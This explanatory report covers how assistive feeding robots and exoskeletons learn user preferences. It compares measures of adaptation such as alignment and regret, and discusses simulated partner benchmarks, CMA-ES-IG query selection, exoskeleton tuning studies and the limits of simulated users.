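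**Weighted sums.** When Park and Collins replaced the Gaussian process with a linear reward, the error levelled off above 10 per cent, and further questions couldn't bring it down to the target. They had generated the users' satisfaction from curved functions, so a weighted sum was bound to fail at some point. The result shows how a linear model behaves when users' preferences aren't linear, but the experiment didn't test how many real users have such preferences.

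**Missing and extra outcomes.** In Park and Collins's test, leaving out an outcome that users cared about raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones raised it only a little. They therefore advise researchers to keep any outcome that could plausibly matter, without adding every possible measurement. But in a reaching task studied by Tien and colleagues, each additional irrelevant input made the trained robot worse, until it folded its arm and spun instead of reaching. Removing such inputs didn't help in their feeding task, where the misleading quantity was one that mattered. Park and Collins measured how well the robot predicted answers, and an irrelevant input may do more damage once a robot starts to optimize.

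**Adapting bodies.** In some simulations, the link between settings and outcomes shifted gradually, with 95 per cent of the change complete after 200 trials, or 400 minutes. In an earlier study, people using exoskeletons took about 330 minutes to adapt. SFIHILO gives recent measurements more influence and learns from the data how quickly to discount old ones. This made its later predictions modestly more accurate than those of a version that weighted all measurements equally. The user's old answers stay useful because they are about outcomes, which the user still values in the same way. The users' priorities never changed in these tests, so the results don't show whether SFIHILO can handle priorities that do change.

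Knowing which outcomes a user values also helps when the device changes. After 1,000 comparisons, Park and Collins restricted half of the settings to narrow ranges, as a new device or a safety rule might, and had the robot choose again without asking any more questions. Across 210 such restrictions, the robot trained with boundary lookahead came closest to the best available setting. Without restrictions, it did about as well as the one trained with information gain.

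SFIHILO has not been tested on people. In the simulation, researchers could check every estimate against the user's true satisfaction, but they can't look that up for a real person. If the robot predicted a person's answer wrongly, researchers would have trouble telling whether the robot had left out an outcome, the person had answered carelessly, or the robot's estimates had lagged behind while the person's body was still adapting.

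## How well do robots adapt when users' priorities differ?

Suppose a feeding robot has worked with one user for a month, and a researcher wants to know whether it has adapted to that person. The researcher could measure several things, and the results can support opposite conclusions.

| Measure | What the researcher looks at | Needs the user's true weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How closely the estimated weights match the true ones in direction | Yes |
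| Regret | How much the user loses because the robot acted on its estimate | Yes |
| Penalty totals | Spills, force and other faults, each on its own | No |
| Success rate | How often the food reached the mouth | No |
| Prediction | How well the estimate predicts the user's answers to new questions | No |
| Ratings | What the user thinks of the robot | No |

The success rate is the least useful of these measures for judging adaptation, since Qin and colleagues' robot almost always delivered the food even when it knew nothing about its users' preferences. Penalty totals are more informative, and forces measured in newtons can be compared across users. But spilling less is an improvement only if the user would have accepted what the robot gave up to do so.

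### Equally close estimates, unequal behaviour

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights ŵ and the true weights w:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\hat w\cdot w}{\lVert \hat w\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weight vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) use a simulated robot that drives along curved paths to show how misleading this measure can be. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6) and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4).

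| | Alignment | Regret on the way to the first destination | Regret on the way to the second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Estimates A and B score equally well on alignment. On the first trip, the user loses more than six times as much with B as with A, but on the second trip B leads to the perfect path. A researcher who tested only the first trip would have picked A, which is the wrong estimate for the second.

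Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the regret has no upper limit unless the alignment is exactly 1, and a nearly perfect score in one situation guarantees nothing in another.

That is a worst case, and a feeding robot is somewhat better protected. If the robot picks the best trajectory for its estimated weights, a few lines of algebra give

$$\text{regret} \le (w-\hat w)\cdot(\Phi_{\text{chosen}}-\Phi_{\text{best}})$$

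where the two Φ terms are the penalty totals of the trajectory that the robot chose and of the one that was best for the user. The loss is therefore limited by the error in each weight times the difference in that penalty. A spoon that holds eight pieces of food can't spill more than eight, so an error of 0.5 in the spill weight adds at most 4 points to the limit. Force has no such natural ceiling.

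Qin and colleagues simulated a user (Setting 1) with weights of 0.01 on force away from the mouth, 0.5 on high force and 10 on spills, and another (Setting 4) with weights of 0.10, 0.005 and 10. If the robot serves the Setting 1 user with the Setting 4 user's weights, the alignment is 0.999, which would look excellent in most studies. But the robot will apply 100 units of high force (10 N over the limit for one second) to avoid spilling one piece of food. The user loses 50 points from the force instead of 10 from the spill, a regret of 40.

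The alignment is so high because spills have by far the largest weight in both vectors, but that depends on the units used to measure each fault. If the designer chooses units so that one unit of each fault carries the same penalty under the default weights, the two users' weights become (1, 10, 10) and (10, 0.1, 10), and the alignment drops to 0.55 even though the users' priorities haven't changed. Alignment is also unaffected by the overall size of the weights, so it is exactly 1 between the default weights and Setting 3, although the two lead to different trade-offs between spills and task reward.

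To see how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew sets of 100 random weight vectors for three robot tasks, treated some of them as users and all of them as estimates, and calculated alignment and reward. The average correlation between the two was between 0.41 and 0.45, depending on the task. Individual correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. For some navigation users, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 produced less than a quarter of the best reward on a normalised scale.

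Reward in one situation also correlated weakly with reward in another for navigation (0.44) and driving (0.48), but strongly for a robot arm serving drinks (0.80). The driving figure is well below the 0.92 that Wilde and colleagues found in their 2020 study, possibly because the later estimates were random, whereas the earlier ones came from a robot that had been learning from answers. Random vectors are mostly poor estimates, and the correlations might be different among the good ones. Still, an easy remedy in simulation is to calculate regret in many situations that the robot didn't train on, and report the alignment only as a supplement.

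### Scores that can't be averaged over users

Comparing users' scores is as difficult for a researcher as it was for the care home with ten residents. If the robot earns 100 points of task reward and its only mistake is spilling two pieces of food, the Setting 1 user scores the attempt at 80 and the Setting 3 user scores it at 99.8. The robot did the same thing for both, so the lower score doesn't mean that it adapted less well to the Setting 1 user. The spills took off 20 points for the Setting 1 user but only 0.2 for the Setting 3 user, whose preferences therefore hardly affect an average of the two scores. Qin and colleagues' average over their four simulated users has this weakness.

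In simulation, a researcher can make rewards more comparable across users by giving every user weights of the same overall size. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots*, scaling each true weight vector to a length of 1. A researcher can also divide the reward by the highest reward possible for that user, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora call relative reward. This measure needs further adjustment when rewards can be positive or negative. It also gives every robot a high score when the task reward is large, since 80 out of 100 and 99.8 out of 100 both look good.

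A better measure of adaptation would be the share of the avoidable loss that the robot avoided. If the Setting 1 user gets 80 points from an unadapted robot, 100 from a fully informed one and 95 from the robot being tested, the tested robot has avoided 15 of the 20 points of avoidable loss, or 75 per cent. The Setting 3 user would have to get 99.95 points for the robot to reach the same percentage. The measure is undefined for users whom the unadapted robot already serves perfectly, but they have nothing to gain from adaptation.

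None of this works for real people, because their true weights are unknown. Researchers can hold back some of a person's answers and check how much probability the estimate gives them, but *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that the resulting number has no direct interpretation and is better for comparing methods than for judging a single robot. The number can also be badly misleading, as it was for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related check that compares a person's ranking of ranges of outcomes with the ranking the reward implies. This check at least covers how often a robot has accidents, which a single pair of trajectories can't show.

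### Five partners for training, 625 for the test

A researcher can test one robot with hundreds of simulated users it has never encountered. *Assistax* provides 630 trained partners for each of its five tasks, which are scratching an itch, brushing teeth, feeding, washing someone in bed and lifting a weak arm.

Each partner has a preferred range of force and a preferred range of speed. The robot earns the full amount inside the range, and outside it the amount is

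$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where x is the force or speed, c is the middle of the range and h is half its width. The default range for force is 1.5 to 3.5 N. A robot that presses with 3.5 N earns everything, at 3.6 N it earns 55 per cent, and at 5 N it earns 4 per cent. It also earns only 4 per cent when it doesn't touch the person, so these partners dislike too little force as much as too much. A separate penalty applies each time the robot breaks contact and touches the person again, which discourages poking.

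The partner's weights determine how a fixed budget of points is divided. Suppose the budget is 10 points and the weights are 3 on speed, 1 on force and 1 on economical movement. The robot can earn up to 6 points for speed and 2 for each of the others. Doubling all the weights would not change this split. Because the highest possible score is the same for every partner, averages across partners are meaningful. However, this scoring cannot represent one partner caring more about everything than another does.

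Preferences count for more, relative to the task, in scratching than in feeding. In scratching, they are worth up to 1,000 points per attempt, the same as the task. In feeding, they are worth up to 1,880, compared with 4,700 for the task. The feeding reward depends on how the robot tilts the spoon rather than how much food it spills, so our spill-averse user isn't among the partners.

To create each partner, the researchers trained a simulated person and a robot together, then discarded the robot. They varied the person's preferences and, in tasks that involve the arm, how well the person could move it. This is feasible because a typical training run takes about 20 minutes, compared with more than eight hours in Erickson and colleagues' simulator. If every partner needs one such run, training 630 of them one after another takes about nine days instead of seven months. A partner's behavior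 also depends on the robot it trained with. When the researchers swapped robots and partners in a sample of 32, some combinations worked badly, and one partner did well only with its own robot.

In the hard version of the test, a new robot trained with the five partners who put the most weight on speed and was then tested with the other 625. The researchers made this split difficult on purpose, by giving the robot little practice with other priorities. The robot scored significantly lower with the new partners than with its training partners. The researchers plot this gap but don't give its size, and they attribute it almost entirely to poor adaptation to new preferences. The robot could still do the task with strangers, but not in the way they preferred. The gap became much smaller when the robot trained with more partners, or when the researchers chose its training partners at random from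 the whole population.

The robot was probably given each stranger's preferences and still didn't satisfy them, so the result doesn't show that it failed to work out what they wanted. Whenever preference rewards are in use, *Assistax* gives both the robot and the simulated person seven extra numbers that contain the preferred ranges and the weights. The description of the partner test doesn't repeat this, but it should apply there too, because the test scores the robot on those same rewards.

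This is therefore a failure of generalisation in a weight-conditioned policy. The network had seen only five sets of preferences, all from one corner of the range, so training did little to teach it how the force weights should affect its behaviour. More varied partners help, which fits this explanation. A robot trained on a handful of residents in one care home could have the same problem.

In either case, the result is little evidence about whether the robot can infer a user's preferences. The robot's network in the partner test has no memory and chooses each action from the current readings alone. Even without the seven numbers, the robot couldn't have watched someone for a minute and revised its estimate of their preferences. A test of inference would have to hide the numbers and give the robot a memory.

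### A robot that visibly improves

People also judge a robot while they are teaching it, and simulations don't measure this. Suppose the robot is nearly sure that a user minds a spill nine times as much as a unit of force. If it chooses questions by information gain, it tends to compare options that it rates as equally bad but that differ greatly, such as five spills against 45 units of force. After ten minutes of answering questions, the user has to choose between two terrible mouthfuls and concludes that the robot has learned nothing.

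Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, designed a method called CMA-ES-IG to avoid this. It combines information gain with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a search method that needs only rankings. Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws many candidate trajectories from a bell curve centred on what the user seems to like.
2. It sorts them into a few clusters and shows the user the middle of each cluster, so that the options are easy to tell apart.
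3. The user ranks them.
4. The program updates its posterior over the weights, and moves the bell curve towards the options that the user ranked highly.

CMA-ES by itself skips the clustering, so its options get better but look more and more alike. The table compares three methods on 100 simulated users, who ranked four trajectories in each of 30 rounds. The scores come from the 2024 version of the study and are averaged over the rounds. The best possible score is 1.

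| Method | Alignment, 8 features | Worth of the options shown, 8 features | Alignment, 32 features | Worth of the options shown, 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| CMA-ES | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

With eight features, information gain learned the weights at least as well as the other methods, but the trajectories it showed people had an average value to them of zero. In the 2025 version, information gain was significantly more accurate than CMA-ES-IG with four or eight features. A feeding robot with seven penalties falls in that range, so a designer who chose CMA-ES-IG would give up a little accuracy in exchange for options that improve. With 16 or 32 features, CMA-ES-IG both learned the weights more accurately and showed people better trajectories. It also took about 5 milliseconds to prepare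 a question with 32 features, compared with 6 seconds for information gain.

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then taught two real robots. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot that used gestures to look happy, sad or angry. The participants ranked three movements at a time and used all three methods with each robot, without knowing which was which. They could save a favourite to look back at, a feature that pilot participants had wanted, and press a button at any time to see the movement the robot currently rated highest.

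| Method | The robot adapted to me (0 to 8) | Easy to use (0 to 8) | Average place in participants' order (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Participants thought the robot adapted significantly more with CMA-ES-IG than with either alternative, and they preferred using CMA-ES-IG. They also found it significantly easier than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain, which agrees with Bıyık and colleagues' result that people find information-gain questions easy. The button that showed the robot's best guess apparently didn't make up for the poor options in the information-gain questions.

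The adaptation ratings differ by about half a point on a nine-point scale. They come from a group of university students so small that Dennler and colleagues combined the results for the two robots. More importantly, the students rated the teaching, so their ratings don't show whether one method gave anyone a better handover than another. Both robots also chose from movements that already did the job. A robot still learning to hold a spoon would not have had such good movements to choose from.

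### Choosing settings for a device on your own body

Research on exoskeletons, powered braces that help people walk or lift, has gone further in testing the result. Wearers feel each setting within a few steps, which is closer to feeling a spoon on the lip than watching a video is. But they choose between control settings, so the experiments show which settings they like, not how they weigh one fault against another.

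In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let people tune an ankle exoskeleton by touching a blank grid on a tablet. One direction changed how strongly the device pushed and the other changed when it pushed, but the participants weren't told this. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), people who had never worn an exoskeleton settled on a preference in an average of one minute and 45 seconds, and the researchers were surprised by how precisely the wearers could identify it. According to a later account from the university, the wearers had first spent a couple of hours finding out what was comfortable.

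Users' choices were repeatable, but they changed over time. First-time users wanted more help as they gained experience, and experienced users wanted much more than beginners. A robot that tuned itself only on the first day would have had the wrong settings by the end of the experiment.

*User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), a study led by Ung Hee Lee, replaced the grid with choices between two settings. A program varied four settings, a neural network trained on earlier wearers' preferences picked the most promising variation, and the user compared it with their previous choice. After at most 50 choices, the researchers tested the final setting against ten random but plausible ones. Participants picked their own setting 88 per cent of the time. Most were repeatedly choosing the same setting by the 45th choice, the university reports in *Choosing exoskeleton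 settings like a Pandora radio station*.

This is the clearest evidence here that a machine can find something a real person prefers from a realistic number of answers. It is weaker evidence for personalisation, because a good average setting might also beat most random ones. A stricter test would have each person blindly compare a setting tuned for them, one tuned for somebody else and a sensible default. Hwang and colleagues did something similar with written scenarios for a household robot, and people picked the matching trajectory at most 65 per cent of the time.

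Other devices provide evidence that people do want different things. *Preference-based assistance optimization for lifting and lowering with a soft back exosuit* (2025) tuned two settings, one for help with lifting and one for help with lowering, using 12 choices per block. The researchers first measured the smallest difference that people could feel, so that the program wouldn't offer choices between settings that felt identical. Each person's preferred settings were consistent but differed from other people's, although most people wanted more help with lifting. The preferred settings also varied with body measurements, whereas height and weight had made no difference to those for the ankle exoskeleton.

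In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), eleven people used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton while they walked on a treadmill, which took 11 minutes on average. Their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5 per cent of a stride, or nearly half a step. They agreed much more closely on one of the four timings, and the researchers suggest that future devices could use the same setting for everyone.

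Some of the spread in preferred settings may reflect indifference, which the study can't rule out because it reports only one setting per person. Moving any timing by 8 per cent of a stride in either direction had no significant effect on the energy used in walking. If the wearers couldn't feel such changes either, two people with the same preferences could have stopped at quite different settings. Repeating the procedure with the same people, as the back exosuit study did, would separate preference from chance.

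Preference tuning doesn't always work. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one person with a prosthetic foot ranked each setting as better or worse than the one before, in a procedure meant to maximise comfort. When they later compared the final setting with the initial one, they preferred the initial one. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but any study of a feeding robot could easily include the same final comparison.

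### What a simulated user never does

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from simulated users, and the simplest ones give the robot an unfair advantage. In Dennler and colleagues' simulations, the program generated each user's rankings with the same choice formula that the robot used to interpret them, so the robot's model of the person was correct by construction. *Assistax* avoids this by training partners that move and react, but notes that they don't capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

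A simulator can measure how hard a spoon presses, but the simulated user feels no discomfort. A real person in pain might tense up, pull away or refuse the next mouthful, and each of these would change both the task and the robot's evidence about that person's preferences. Someone may also put up with a sore lip out of politeness, which would leave the robot with no evidence of the discomfort.

**Fatigue.** The simulated users answered their thirtieth ranking as carefully as their first, but Shankar and colleagues' participants with paralysis had to abandon their comparisons. *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement*, a review, identifies long tuning time as the main drawback of methods that keep adjusting a device to its wearer, because it tires people and makes more of them drop out. Those who drop out may well have the most unusual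 needs, and averaging over only the people who finished would then make a study's results look better than they should.

Most studies simulate users' inconsistency as random errors, which are easy to simulate. But the exoskeleton wearers' priorities changed in one direction, towards more help. Even Park and Collins's simulated users, whose bodies adapt to the device, never change their priorities.

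A simulated user has only the preferences its programmer gave it. Exoskeleton researchers usually tune a device to reduce the energy used in walking, because they can measure it. Elliott Rouse, who worked on both ankle studies, objects that people can barely perceive changes in their own energy use. The participants in Schäfer and colleagues' study seem to have tuned for something else as well, probably comfort, since their preferred settings weren't at a clear minimum of energy use.

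The same experiment turned up another candidate, the feeling of being in control. On a questionnaire about whether they felt in control of their own movements, participants scored 0.80 out of 1 when the exoskeleton was passive and 0.49 when it helped them using the setting they had picked as the best available. Somebody who already depends on others to eat might care more about feeling in charge of a meal than about a few crumbs, but a robot that weighs only spills, force and speed can't take that into account.

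Users' preferences can also conflict with what is good for them. Choe (2026), in *Balancing Biomechanics and Preference in Assistive Device Tuning via Metric-Regularized Optimization*, measured this conflict in nine stroke survivors who used a device that stimulates the calf muscles. The conflict can't arise with a simulated user, whose score defines success. It would arise in a care home, where a resident might like large, fast mouthfuls that a speech therapist considers a choking risk, and a robot with zero regret would serve the food that way.
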